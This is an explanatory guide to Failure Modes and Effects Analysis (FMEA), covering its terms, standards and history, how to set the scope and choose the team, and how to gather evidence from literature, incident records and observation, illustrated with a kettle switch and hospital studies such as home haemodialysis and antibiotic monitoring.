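# Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA): how it is done, what evidence it rests on, and how it is adapted to AI systems

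## What FMEA is and the terms it uses

Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is a structured method for working out how a product or process could fail before it does, and for removing the worst of those failures. A team divides the product or process into parts or steps and writes down what each one has to do. It then lists how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what effects it would have. The method began with American military equipment in the 1940s and is now routine in aerospace, car manufacture and healthcare. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), which applies to hardware, software, processes that include human action, and the interfaces between them.

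An FMEA produces a worksheet, a ranking and a list of actions. The worksheet is a table with one row for each chain of cause, failure mode and effect. The ranking orders the rows so that effort goes to the failures that matter most. The actions are the resulting changes to the design or process, and the worksheet and ranking are of little use without them. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a corrective action as a documented change "implemented and validated" to correct the cause of a failure, so an untested recommendation does not qualify. The standard's foreword says that probably the greatest criticism of the method was its limited use in improving designs, and attributes this to analyses done too late or in isolation from the design work.

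The contents list of IEC's standard gives the order of work. The team first divides the item or process into elements and identifies the functions and performance standard of each. It then identifies the failure modes, existing controls, local and final effects, and causes, in that order. Finally, it judges which failure modes matter most and chooses actions. IEC treats causes as something an FMEA "may" include. Because they come after effects, a team need not trace the causes of failures that have no consequence worth preventing.

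### One row of a worksheet

An electric kettle switches itself off because steam from the boiling water reaches a small metal disc, which bends in the heat and pushes a switch open. (In electrical usage an open switch passes no current.) Suppose that the switch fails to open. The row for that failure might look like this, turned on its side to fit:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Disconnect the heating element within 20 seconds of the water coming to the boil |
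| Failure mode | Switch fails to open |
| Cause | Contacts weld together after repeated sparking |
| Local effect | Heating element stays on |
| End effect | Kettle boils dry; the base overheats and may start a fire |
| Controls | Endurance test of the switch before production; a second, heat-sensitive cut-out under the element |

A **function** is what a part, system or process step has to do, stated so that people can tell whether it did. Marvin Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* ties every failure to a required function, and counts performance outside the requirement as failure, along with complete loss of the function. The table specifies 20 seconds because, without a figure, two engineers could watch a kettle click off after a minute of hard boiling and disagree about whether it had failed.

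A **failure mode** is the specific way an item fails, such as performing its function late, wrongly or not at all. Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, gives examples from three kinds of system: a valve that does not open, a software timer that runs out too early, and a function lost because of something a person did or did not do.

Newcomers often write a cause in the failure mode column. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) reserves "failure mode" for what happened, as opposed to what caused it. One of its examples is a circuit breaker that fails to open, much like the kettle switch. NASA's *Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a procedure for spacecraft and instruments, also defines the mode independently of the reason for the failure. Keeping the two separate helps a team find other causes of the same failure. Limescale in the steam channel can also keep the kettle switch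 closed, and it needs a different remedy from welded contacts. A team that had entered "welded contacts" as the failure mode might have missed the limescale. The Department of Defense's definition was looser because it included the impact on the equipment's operation, which allows part of the effect to be entered in the failure mode column.

A **cause** is the condition or event that produces a failure mode. Besides physical wear, the Department's definition covers design defects, quality defects and the use of a part in an unsuitable job. An **effect** is the result of the failure mode, first locally and finally for the person or system at the end of the chain.

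A **control** is anything already in place that prevents a cause or detects a failure before it does harm. The endurance test in the table helps prevent the cause, since it should expose contacts that weld too easily before the kettle goes into production. The second cut-out doesn't stop the switch from failing, but it senses the overheating and breaks the circuit. Without it, the switch would be what reliability engineers call a single failure point, an item whose failure brings down the whole system with no backup or alternative procedure to compensate.

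Each row usually also includes three ratings from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. **Severity** is how bad the effect is, **occurrence** is how often the cause arises, and **detection** is how hard the failure is to catch. Many teams multiply the three into a **risk priority number** (RPN) and rank the rows by it. Occurrence depends on **exposure**, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, but worksheets often leave it out. For example, five stuck switches in a thousand boilings is a failure rate 10,000 times higher than five in ten million.

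### Why the same event changes column

A kettle contains a switch, and the switch contains a pair of contacts. Engineers call these layers indenture levels, and a team can do an FMEA at any of them. "Switch fails to open" appears in all three rows below, in a different column each time.

| Item under analysis | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Sparking melts the metal surface | Contacts weld together | **Switch fails to open** |
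| Switch | Contacts weld together | **Switch fails to open** | Kettle does not stop heating |
| Kettle | **Switch fails to open** | Kettle does not stop heating | Kettle boils dry and its base overheats |

The same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which item the team has chosen to analyse, because a failure mode is always the failure of a particular item to perform its function. The stuck switch is an effect for the engineer who designs the contacts, a failure mode for the engineer who designs the switch, and, for the kettle factory, one possible cause of a kettle that will not turn off.

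When people in FMEA meetings disagree about which column an event belongs in, they often have different levels of the system in mind, and naming the item at the top of the worksheet settles most of these disagreements. The Department of Defense required the item to be named there, with a separate worksheet or group of worksheets for each successive level. It also split effects into a local effect on the item itself, an effect at the next higher level, and an end effect on the whole system. The vocabulary entry *failure modes and effects analysis* (2015) in Electropedia also includes effects "at various indenture levels" in its definition of the method. The entry rejects an older name still found in the literature, "fault mode and effects analysis". IEC reasons that a fault is a state and so cannot have a mode, whereas a failure mode is a change of state.

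### Functional, design and process FMEA, and FMECA

A **functional FMEA** works from a list of what the system must do, without regard to the parts that will do it. Its failure modes are general, such as no output, output at the wrong time or incorrect output. A team can therefore begin while the design is still a block diagram, though it cannot yet say much about how likely a failure is.

A **design FMEA** examines a product's design for weaknesses. For the car industry, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2020) describes it as analysing the functions of a system, subsystem or component within a stated boundary, along with the relationships among its elements and with things outside the boundary. It overlaps with a functional FMEA because a good design FMEA also starts from functions, but a design FMEA has actual parts to attach them to.

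A **process FMEA** examines the steps by which people or machines make or do something. For example, the kettle's design may be faultless, but the failure mode is that an assembly worker fits the metal disc the wrong way round. The effect on the person using the kettle is the same as before, but the remedy is now in the factory, perhaps a disc with a notch so that it fits only one way. A hospital's procedure for giving a drug is also a process.

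**FMECA** (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis) is FMEA with an added ranking of failures by severity and probability. Sources differ on where FMEA ends and FMECA begins. The Department of Defense included severity classification in FMEA and called the analysis FMECA only when it combined severity with probability of occurrence. IEC uses the name FMECA whenever the criticality ranking involves at least severity, and its standard treats the RPN as one way of assigning criticality. By that definition, most of what the car industry calls FMEA is FMECA. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to which ratings its worksheet contains.

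### Fault tree analysis and STPA

FMEA works from the bottom up, starting with the failure of a part or step and tracing its consequences. **Fault tree analysis** works from the top down. The analyst starts with an accident, such as a fire that began at the kettle, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it, linking them with "and" and "or". One such combination is that the switch fails to open, the second cut-out also fails, and nobody is in the room. This method suits failures that cause harm only in combination, which FMEA handles badly because each row normally follows one failure at a time.

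**System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, can find hazards even when no part has failed. The analyst maps which people and devices control which others, then looks for situations in which giving a control action wrongly, omitting it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon would be unsafe. For example, if someone leaves the kettle's lid open, too little steam may reach the disc and the water keeps boiling, although every component works as designed. An FMEA that considered only broken parts would miss this.

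### History and current standards

The US military issued the first formal procedure, MIL-P-1629, in 1949. By the early 1960s NASA's contractors were using versions of the method under various names, and in 1966 NASA released its own procedure for the Apollo programme. Civil aviation had a published procedure a year later. In 1980 the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-1629A, which replaced a 1974 standard for ships and another from 1977. Most of the vocabulary above comes from MIL-STD-1629A or its predecessors. The Department withdrew the standard in August 1998, but military and space projects still use it.

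Ford brought the method into car manufacture in the 1970s, after the fuel-tank fires in its Pinto, and applied it to production processes as well as designs. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors later shared a manual, first published in 1993. Its fourth and last edition was AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2008). Hospitals began using the method in the 1990s, and medication errors were among the early subjects. The US Department of Veterans Affairs later wrote a version for healthcare.

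Three documents now matter most for someone starting an FMEA:

- **IEC 60812:2018** is the third edition of the general standard and the natural choice outside the car industry. IEC gives it a stability date of 2029, so a new edition before then is unlikely. It has annexes on tailoring the analysis to different applications, but it gives no specific guidance for safety applications.
- **The AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook** merged the American car industry's manual with that of the German carmakers' association, the VDA. AIAG (2019) announced the first edition in June 2019, with a seven-step procedure and a table of "action priorities" in place of the RPN. An errata sheet followed, and no second edition appears to have come out since. AIAG names Ford, GM, Stellantis, Volkswagen and BMW among the carmakers that accept it.
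- **SAE J1739** covers design and process FMEA, again for vehicles, and includes rating charts and worksheets. Its current form is SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), which carries the status "stabilized". SAE International (2011) explains that label as frozen at the last active revision, and for J1739 that revision dates from January 2021. A further SAE International entry of June 2026 has the same status and the same revision date.

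Both car-industry documents also cover a supplement called FMEA-MSR, for monitoring and system response. It examines failures that arise while a customer is driving, and whether the vehicle or driver detects them in time to reach a safe state. A supplier needs a documented reason and its customer's agreement to depart from J1739, so contracts often determine which standard is used.

### Terms from machine learning

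The 1980 standard excluded software. The IEC standard covers it, and engineers now apply FMEA to machine-learning systems, whose behaviour nobody wrote out line by line. A **machine-learning model** is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. The **machine-learning pipeline** is the sequence of steps from requesting data to training, deploying and monitoring such a model, so it suits a process FMEA. A **language model** is a machine-learning model that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. An **agent** is a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. Its failure modes include wrong answers and wrong actions, such as deleting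 the wrong file or paying the same invoice twice.

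## Setting the scope, mapping the system and choosing the team

The choices a team makes before writing the first row limit what the FMEA can find, since nobody will list a failure that lies outside the boundary or below the chosen level of detail. These choices also set the cost, which leads to disputes. In *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide*, Duphily (2009) describes the usual dispute in the American space industry, where the buyer wants failures traced down to individual parts and the contractor, with limited resources, wants to go only as deep as necessary. Duphily recommends agreeing on the scope early, preferably before signing the contract, because a vague scope leads to delays and rising costs.

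### Subject, boundary and level of detail

The best candidates for an FMEA are products or processes that are new, have recently changed or have already caused harm. Many of them are too big to analyse whole. In 2020 the National University Hospital in Singapore was preparing to let patients with kidney failure give themselves haemodialysis at home, in which a machine draws blood out through a needle, cleans it and returns it. Haroon, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, divided the new programme into four areas: setting it up, training staff and patients, moving patients from hospital to home, and long-term treatment. They judged the move home the riskiest and analysed it in detail, identifying 34 steps and 59 failure modes. They worked out remedies only for the nine steps involving the needles and the blood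 vessel they enter. The failures in those steps had an average RPN of 135, against 38 for all 59.

This made the work manageable, but many of the remedies were better training, one of the areas they had not analysed in detail. A team can keep its list of failures short in this way as long as it can still change things outside the boundary.

A company that has analysed a similar product can start from a baseline FMEA, a worksheet containing lessons from earlier projects. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the quality centre of the German carmakers' association, recommends this as a way to cut costs. The team still has to check each old row against the new design.

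The **boundary** is a line on a diagram. Things inside it get their own rows, and things outside it appear only as sources of inputs or receivers of outputs. If a kettle engineer draws the line around the switch alone, the analysis will be short, but it may miss limescale that stops steam from reaching the switch, because the steam channel is a different part. A line around the whole kettle includes the channel and the lid, but requires more rows and more people. The Department of Defense also had contractors list the items they had left out, with reasons, so that later readers could tell which omissions were deliberate.

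The **level of detail** is the size of the smallest item or step that gets its own row. If the level is too coarse, the analysis hides causes. For example, "Kettle does not stop heating, because of a switch fault" doesn't tell an engineer what to redesign. But if the team gives a row to every screw and rivet, it will write hundreds of rows that end in "no effect", which will make a serious failure such as welded switch contacts hard to find.

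The Department of Defense based the depth of analysis on the severity of the possible failure. Where a failure could kill, cause severe injury or lose the mission, contractors analyzed the system down to the lowest level at which an item's failure could still have one of those effects. Elsewhere they stopped at the level at which a mechanic would repair or replace the item. For a kettle, this would mean analyzing the switch down to its contacts, which can start a fire, but treating the indicator light as a single item. Duphily uses a related rule for spacecraft electronics. Engineers examine individual parts where a unit contains its own backup or fault-detection circuit, because one part may disable both the main circuit and the circuit meant to protect it.

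### Interfaces, operating conditions and assumptions

An **interface** is where something passes from one item to another, such as electricity, heat, water, a signal or a patient. Duphily describes a failed component that keeps heating its neighbours because nobody can disconnect it from the power supply, and a faulty driver circuit that can overload every component on an antenna before anyone switches it off. The neighbours and the antenna had no faults of their own, so analysing either one alone would have found nothing.

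Thirteen of the 59 home haemodialysis failure modes concerned setting up the equipment. Most were mismatches at the interface between the equipment and the house, such as the wrong type of power socket, too little water pressure or a drain at the wrong height. A dialysis machine that passed every factory test could still be unusable in a home with one of these problems.

Rowzee (2020), in *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach*, claims that most design-related causes of failure arise at interfaces, and criticises the car industry's handbook for focusing mainly on causes within components. She gives no count, and her article is sponsored and promotes a company's FMEA software. Her criticism is still a good reason to list the interfaces separately before analysing the parts, and to give each interface its own rows.

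The team also has to write down the conditions in which the item is supposed to work. For a kettle, these might be normal mains voltage, water between the minimum and maximum marks, and a closed lid. Each assumption removes failures from the worksheet. A team that assumes a closed lid won't list an open lid as a cause, so it should make that assumption only if it has decided that someone else is responsible for open lids. The Department of Defense required contractors to describe the environment, mission phases and modes of operation, and to record their assumptions, before the analysis began. On a hospital ward, the team would similarly need to consider night shifts, temporary staff and days when every bed is full.

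The Singapore hospital stated two such restrictions. It would accept only patients with a caregiver at home and exclude those whose blood flowed through a tunnelled catheter, a tube that stays in a vein, because these patients have a higher risk of adverse incidents. The caregiver rule was mainly meant to reassure people, as Haroon and colleagues knew of no evidence that a caregiver reduces adverse events.

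### The map and the functions

The map of a product is a block diagram, with a box for each part, lines for what passes between parts, and a boundary around the outside. The Department of Defense required every input and output to be labelled and every box to be numbered, so that a reader could trace a worksheet row to its place in the system. It also required a reliability block diagram, which distinguishes blocks that must all work from blocks that can stand in for one another. In the kettle's reliability diagram, the switch and the heat-sensitive cut-out would sit side by side, since either can break the circuit.

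For a process, the map is a flowchart of the steps in the order people do them, including handovers. The people who do the work need to correct it. The hospital team in *Proactive Risk Assessment of Blood Transfusion Process, in Pediatric Emergency* used interviews and a two-hour group discussion to draft, amend and approve its diagram before listing any failures.

Each box or step then needs a function that someone could test. "Deliver medicine safely" is too vague, like "switch the kettle off" without the 20 seconds. To repair it, the team asks what has to reach whom, in what amount, by when, and how an observer could tell. One vague function usually becomes several exact ones. For a nurse giving a scheduled tablet on a ward, they might be these:

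| Step | What must be true at the end of the step |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the chart | The nurse has identified the drug, dose and time of the next tablet due |
| 2. Take the tablet from the cabinet | The drug and strength in the cup match the chart |
| 3. Identify the patient | The name and date of birth on the wristband match the chart |
| 4. Give the tablet | The patient swallows it within 30 minutes of the time on the chart |
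| 5. Record the dose | The chart shows the drug, dose, time and nurse's initials before the nurse leaves the bedside |

The team can now derive failure modes almost mechanically, such as a tablet of the wrong strength or a dose taken two hours late. The 30-minute limit is only an illustration. A real team would take the limit from a pharmacist or hospital policy, and might need different limits for a painkiller and a drug for Parkinson's disease. If nobody can supply a limit, the team has found a gap in the requirements before listing any failures.

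The table also sets the boundary of the analysis. It starts after the prescription is on the chart, so prescribing the wrong drug is out of scope. The prescription is an interface that the team must either examine or hand to someone else.

### Who belongs in the team

Designers know what each part is for and where the safety margins are thin. Operators know how people really use the system, including under difficult conditions, and maintainers know what wears out and which alarms staff have learned to ignore. Duphily points out that no single person knows all of this, and wants a spacecraft's future operators on the team with its designers. VDA QMC adds customers and suppliers, and wants them involved early because late changes are expensive.

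Some useful team members are easy to overlook. The 11-person blood transfusion team included a secretary, a laboratory technician and a blood bank officer, who see parts of the process that bedside doctors and nurses do not.

The team also needs someone with the authority to change the design or procedure. Otherwise, it can only request changes from people who did not take part in the analysis.

A facilitator keeps the discussion in order, applies the ratings consistently and fills in the worksheet. The clinical team in *Failure mode and effects analysis: A community practice perspective* first tried to work without one, dividing the work among individuals and small groups, but this failed because people lacked time and confidence. The team then held weekly open sessions in which a facilitator put the process map on a screen and whoever came that day chose the steps they knew best. The drawback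 is that no step gets the whole team's attention.

The Singapore hospital had a harder staffing problem because nobody there had run a home haemodialysis programme. It worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London, which had decades of experience. The eight Singapore members included three kidney specialists, a newly trained home-dialysis nurse, an administrator, a member of the clinical governance staff who regularly conducted FMEAs, and a doctor from another institution with training in healthcare quality. The Royal Free provided a kidney specialist, two nurse managers, two senior technologists and two patients who had each been on home haemodialysis for more than ten years. (The paper's abstract mentions only one patient.) Patients operate the dialysis machine themselves at home, so these two had experience that no member of staff could replace.

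The two hospitals mapped the process and analysed the move home separately, then agreed on a joint version by video. London contributed its established procedures and its record of what had gone wrong, while Singapore contributed the problems of a hospital starting from nothing in a city with different housing and a different climate. Singapore also departed from London's controls, planning to check patients' skills every two months instead of every six. Working separately first was sensible, because a novice team that starts from an expert's map is likely to overlook whatever the expert overlooked. But because the published list is a merged one, we can't tell how much either team would have missed alone.

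### How long it takes

The Singapore and London teams held five meetings of about two hours, or 150 person-hours if all 15 people attended every time. When Shebl, Franklin and colleagues interviewed healthcare professionals about FMEA, most liked its structure and the mix of people involved, but the time it took was one of the things most likely to limit its use.

Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, measured that limit in a Finnish hospital department for children and adolescents, with 70 beds and about 400 staff. Over six months in 2024, 19 topics came forward and teams completed eight. Seven fell through because the participants had no time. In three more cases the person responsible thought an FMEA unnecessary, and one unit was interested but could not find a suitable process. The completed analyses were small:

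| Process | People | Meeting hours | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botox treatment | 5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Brain injury care | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Changes at the neurology outpatient clinic | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| New role for assistant nurse managers | 4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Digital application for patients | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| New electronic patient record | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Glass bottles for pasteurising breast milk | 3 | 2 | 5 |
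| Smart infusion pumps | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **59** |

Multiplying people by hours gives about 100 person-hours for all eight, or 12 to 13 person-hours each. The teams planned 52 corrective actions, but the paper does not report whether anyone carried them out. Its counts are also a little uncertain, because a separate table of ratings lists only 53 failure modes.

Other hospitals have needed much longer. *Prospective risk analysis of health care processes* (Habraken, van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2009) found that 13 Dutch analyses took an average of 69 person-hours, excluding report writing. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, from a British radiotherapy centre, cites published times from 30 to 258 hours. The centre also tried a quick version with a single team meeting, which produced 40 failure modes, fewer and coarser than in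 earlier studies. It decided to add a second meeting in future.

The Finnish analyses were probably quick because the processes were narrow, one leader who already worked in the department ran every meeting, and the teams were small. But the small teams lacked some relevant expertise. Two senior nurses and the leader assessed the new electronic record for intensive care, without a doctor or anyone from the software side. The infusion pump team consisted of nurse managers and the leader, with nobody who maintains the pumps.

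The pace of earlier analyses can help a team choose a scope. Twenty-four hours for 59 failure modes is about 24 minutes each, including the time to describe the process, rate the failures and plan actions. At that pace, two two-hour meetings cover about ten failure modes. The haemodialysis teams found 1.7 failure modes per step, so ten would correspond to a process of roughly six steps, about the size of the tablet example. If the team split every step into five, it would need ten meetings instead of two. These are rough estimates from two studies, and the pace was fast, but they show that a team could not analyse "medication on the ward" in an afternoon.

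Given seven cancellations out of 19, it makes sense to agree on people's time before setting the boundary. If time is short, the team should cover fewer steps but keep the range of people, since a narrow analysis can be extended later and a missing maintainer leaves gaps that nobody else may notice. However, the easiest process to schedule may not be the most dangerous. A manager who drops a topic for lack of time should record it as unexamined and set a date to examine it.

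### When to start and when to reopen the analysis

An FMEA of a process can start as soon as there is a draft procedure. For spacecraft, Duphily places a functional FMEA before the preliminary design review and the detailed work on interfaces and parts before the critical design review, when the design is largely settled. The Department of Defense preferred a rough analysis delivered on time to a detailed one delivered late, and held that an analysis contributed nothing to a project decision if it had no usable result by then. Seven of the eight Finnish analyses concerned a new process or a recent change, and only one began with reported harm.

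A design change reopens the analysis, even if it was made to remove a failure that the FMEA had found, because the new part can fail in new ways. Duphily has engineers repeat the affected part of the analysis, then trace the results upwards to see whether the effect on the whole system has changed. The analysis should also be reopened when testing or use reveals a failure that is missing from the worksheet, or when an assumption no longer holds. For example, Haroon and colleagues expect to review the risks in detail when the Singapore hospital admits patients with catheters, whom one of its original restrictions excluded. They also planned a second FMEA for after the programme had begun, when Singapore would have its own home patients to ask.

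## Gathering the evidence: literature, records, observation and interviews

Once a team has a map and a list of functions, it can start filling in failure modes, causes and effects. The obvious but incomplete way to do this is to ask a group of people who know the process what goes wrong. A study of two English hospital teams measured how much this method leaves out.

### What two hospital teams missed

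Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked two FMEAs of the same process against other evidence. The teams came from two teaching hospitals run by the same NHS trust. Each team analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Staff therefore measure the drug's level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose. Further details come from the doctoral thesis behind the paper, Shebl (2010), *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*.

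Before the teams met, Shebl shadowed ward pharmacists for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories, joined senior doctors' rounds and watched nurses prepare and give the drugs. She drew a flowchart from these observations and did not show it to the teams. Their maps had the same main steps as hers, in more detail. This was encouraging but not a hard test, since the teams had been told where the process started and ended. A good map can also still lead to an incomplete list of failures.

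The researchers then asked for comments from the 56 people who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Four agreed and three replied, all of them senior doctors, so no nurse, pharmacist or laboratory worker outside the teams reviewed the results. Two of the doctors found nothing missing, though one questioned the ratings. The third named several omissions, including a proper history of penicillin allergy. The most important omission was that doctors interpret a drug's blood level without checking when the patient had the last dose and when the sample was taken. The level falls between doses, so the result is hard to interpret without both times. In this doctor's experience, this was the most common failing of all, and the other hospital's team had listed a version of it. The 53 people who did not comment might have identified other omissions.

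The researchers made a larger check against the incident database, which held 52 reports about the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009. They excluded reports outside the scope of the FMEAs, such as those about children and dialysis patients, and reports that did not name the drug, which left 22. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Of the nine they had missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. (The thesis counts 23 reports and 14 matches, with the same nine missed.) The teams had thought of doses given at the wrong time, at the wrong rate or delayed while staff waited for a blood result, but neither had listed omitted doses, the most common type of report.

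The British radiotherapy centre in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* had a similar experience. Its team had not foreseen 13 of 38 reported incidents. Of these, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times and two were scans that nobody took. The team had mostly discussed things people did wrong, and had largely overlooked things they did late or not at all. The paper cites another radiotherapy study in which an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents. Across the three comparisons, the teams had therefore foreseen 59, 66 and 61 per cent of incidents. The comparisons are small, but their results are close enough that a team working from memory should expect to miss a substantial share of the incidents its own colleagues have already reported.

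Incident reports are a much worse guide to how often failures happen. Both of Shebl's teams estimated that doctors prescribed a wrong dose about once a week, or roughly 156 times in three years, but the database had only two such reports. Under-reporting can explain the gap. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which voluntary reports picked up only 1 per cent of prescribing errors, which would be one or two reports out of 156. A 2006 audit in the same trust found that 9 of 19 gentamicin patients had an incorrect first dose within four weeks, so the teams' estimate was, if anything, too low.

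The reports also differed from the teams' scores on severity. Every reported incident had caused minor harm or none, but the teams mostly gave the matching failures 5 to 7 out of 10. The researchers suggest that people filing a report had seen how the patient fared, while the teams may have imagined the worst. According to the thesis, the correlations between the teams' scores and the database's were -0.17 for severity and -0.09 for probability. With so few incidents, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper gives the correlations as 0.42 and 0.77, but the thesis shows that these are the p-values.

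Shebl also spent 26 days in 2008 measuring some of the failures directly, in the laboratory and on the wards. One team had guessed that staff failed to report half of all toxic blood levels to the ward by telephone, and she found exactly that rate, though from only six cases. But a team had put the chance of a drug chart lacking monitoring guidelines at 1 in 15,000, and she found that 10 of 68 charts lacked them. By then the laboratory had stopped analysing samples in batches twice a day, which removed a cause of delay that both teams had listed a year earlier.

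The researchers conclude that teams need sources such as audits and incident reports in addition to their own experience. They also argue that multiplying the three ratings is mathematically unsound.

### Reviewing the literature

A literature review finds failures that have happened elsewhere. It works best one function at a time, with a question that describes the setting and the ways the function could fail. For the tablet round, the question might be, "How often do patients on hospital wards get a scheduled tablet late or not at all, and how does it happen?" The search terms should include words for the failure, such as "missed", "omitted" and "delayed", because these also find audits, accident investigations and recall notices. A search for "FMEA" and the name of the process will mostly find other teams' worksheets.

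The team should write its inclusion rules before it starts reading, or it will tend to keep whatever agrees with its own experience. A reasonable rule is to keep documents that describe an actual failure and give enough detail about the setting to allow a comparison. To support a frequency, a document must also give the exposure (how many doses, hours or charts the failures came from) and explain how anyone looked for the failures. A report of a single accident can't support a frequency, but it is good evidence for a failure mode or a cause. A warning that isn't based on an actual event can go on the list of interview questions. The team can reasonably stop searching when several documents in a row add no new failure mode or cause.

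Suppose a team at another hospital wants to add Shebl's finding, that 10 of 68 charts lacked the monitoring guidelines, to its FMEA table. The chart's function is to tell staff when to take blood samples, and the failure mode is that the guidelines are missing. The finding doesn't show why they were missing or whether any patient was harmed, so the cause and effect cells stay empty until someone asks the ward pharmacists. The team records the frequency as 10 of 68 charts, and notes that they came from one English hospital in autumn 2008 and that all belonged to patients whose blood levels were out of range. That last condition matters because these patients may have had worse charts than others. The row also needs the name of the source so that a later reader can check it.

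The team should judge whether a failure carries over from another system by checking whether the conditions that caused it exist in its own. For example, a hospital should copy another hospital's row about batch delays if its own laboratory also analyses samples in batches, even if it uses different drugs. If its laboratory analyses samples as they arrive, it should leave the row out, even if the drugs are the same. The team then checks whether its own controls would stop the failure, and whether the effect would be as bad. Often the failure mode carries over but its frequency doesn't. When the team can't tell whether a failure carries over, it should keep the row and mark it as unconfirmed, because a reviewer can delete it later but wouldn't know to look for it if it were missing.

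When there are no good studies on a question, an FMEA needs other evidence. *Cause and Effect Analysis between Influencing Factors Related to Environmental Conditions*, a study of bacteria on the carcasses of hunted animals, first rated handling failures from the researchers' own expertise. Because those ratings included personal bias, the researchers added a second set based on a fixed order of evidence: their own measurements where they had them, then other published research, and only then hunters' experience from grey literature (documents outside the scientific journals). Most FMEAs could use the same order, provided the worksheet shows which source each entry came from.

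Published literature has its own gaps because manufacturers rarely publish their failures, and researchers study the ones that are easy to count or have hurt somebody. An unremarkable failure in an unusual process may not appear in the literature at all.

### Earlier FMEAs and failure-rate handbooks

Earlier FMEAs are the quickest source of failure modes and causes. In healthcare, reviews make them fairly easy to find. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (Färlin-Helin, Suominen and Tuominen, 2025), for example, covers 18 papers, found by searching six databases, on 21 processes in children's hospital care. But an old worksheet records only what another team thought of. If that team worked from memory, its list probably has the same sort of gaps as the two antibiotic teams' lists. Its ratings also apply to somebody else's staff and equipment. It is better to make a first list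 before reading an old worksheet.

Failure-rate handbooks list the number of failures per million hours for standard parts, and some also divide the failures by mode. To take invented figures, if a handbook gave a switch 0.2 failures per million hours, and 30 per cent of failed switches had stuck closed, the rate for that failure mode would be 0.06 per million hours. This number is less exact than it looks. A kettle switch wears out with each boiling, so a rate per hour suits it badly, and the handbook's switches may have been used in easier conditions. Some of the data are also old. MIL-HDBK-217, the American military's handbook for electronic parts, was last revised in 1995. Handbooks don't help with software, design mistakes or human actions.

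### Incident and repair records

The team's own records are the best evidence that a failure can happen here. Repair logs and warranty returns show which parts failed and, if someone knows how many are in use, how often. Many industrial companies use a formal system called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system) to track each failure from the first report, through the search for its cause, to the correction. A plain repair log is less informative. It may record only "Replaced switch", which doesn't show whether the contacts had welded or limescale had blocked the steam, so the team may have to find the mechanic or the old switch.

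Records can also help a team decide where to look first. In *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees* (2026), a medical school's simulation centre sorted 22 equipment incidents and found that 13 involved either audiovisual and network problems or the power and mechanics of its manikins. It chose those two categories for detailed analysis. However, these are counts, not rates, so a manikin in use all day can have more reports than one that is rarely used, even if it is more reliable.

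Someone compares each incident report with the worksheet and either links it to an existing row or adds a new row. The radiotherapy department in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024) gave this job to a physicist with FMEA training. Staff sometimes reported an issue as new when the database already had a failure mode for it, so somebody who knew the worksheet had to check. Other safety officers interviewed the people involved and worked out which safeguards had failed, which short reports often leave out.

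It also helps to check who files the reports. At the British radiotherapy centre, physicists and radiographers had filed all 38 reports, and doctors had filed none. Yet seven of the incidents happened at the decision to treat, where a doctor fills in the form that starts the process. The team's FMEA had only two failure modes for that step. If a profession reports nothing, the team should interview its members before concluding that their work goes well.

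### Watching the work

Observation shows how people actually do a job, including the shortcuts they wouldn't think to mention. Yousefinezhadi, Nobari and colleagues (2016), in *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, combined observation with documents and group discussions among staff in two Tehran intensive care units. They listed 378 potential failures across 180 activities in one hospital and 184 across 99 in the other.

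An observer should follow the work across handovers and at difficult times, such as the night shift, and note what people do when the instructions don't fit. Comparing these notes with the map will show steps that staff skip and steps that nobody wrote down. But observation will miss most rare failures. If nurses miss one dose in a thousand, someone who watches a hundred doses has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen. People are also more careful when someone is watching them. Some events are also hard to observe. Shebl could not plan to be present when staff drew blood or took results over the telephone, so she had to ask nurses and pharmacists about those steps.

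A hospital can study how its staff handle emergencies by simulating them. *Documentation framework for healthcare simulation quality improvement activities* describes staff caring for simulated patients in the real hospital environment, and an FMEA used to rank the problems that came up. Such a simulation can reveal, for example, that a trolley doesn't fit into the lift, without putting a real patient at risk.

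### What to ask designers, managers and operators

Designers can explain what they assumed about a part's use and where they had doubts, which the drawings may not show. A kettle designer, for example, may know that the endurance test used soft water, or that the cheaper of two switches was chosen for its price. But designers tend to picture the product being used as they intended. They may also play down a weak point because it reflects badly on their work, or because admitting it would reopen a design that everyone has approved.

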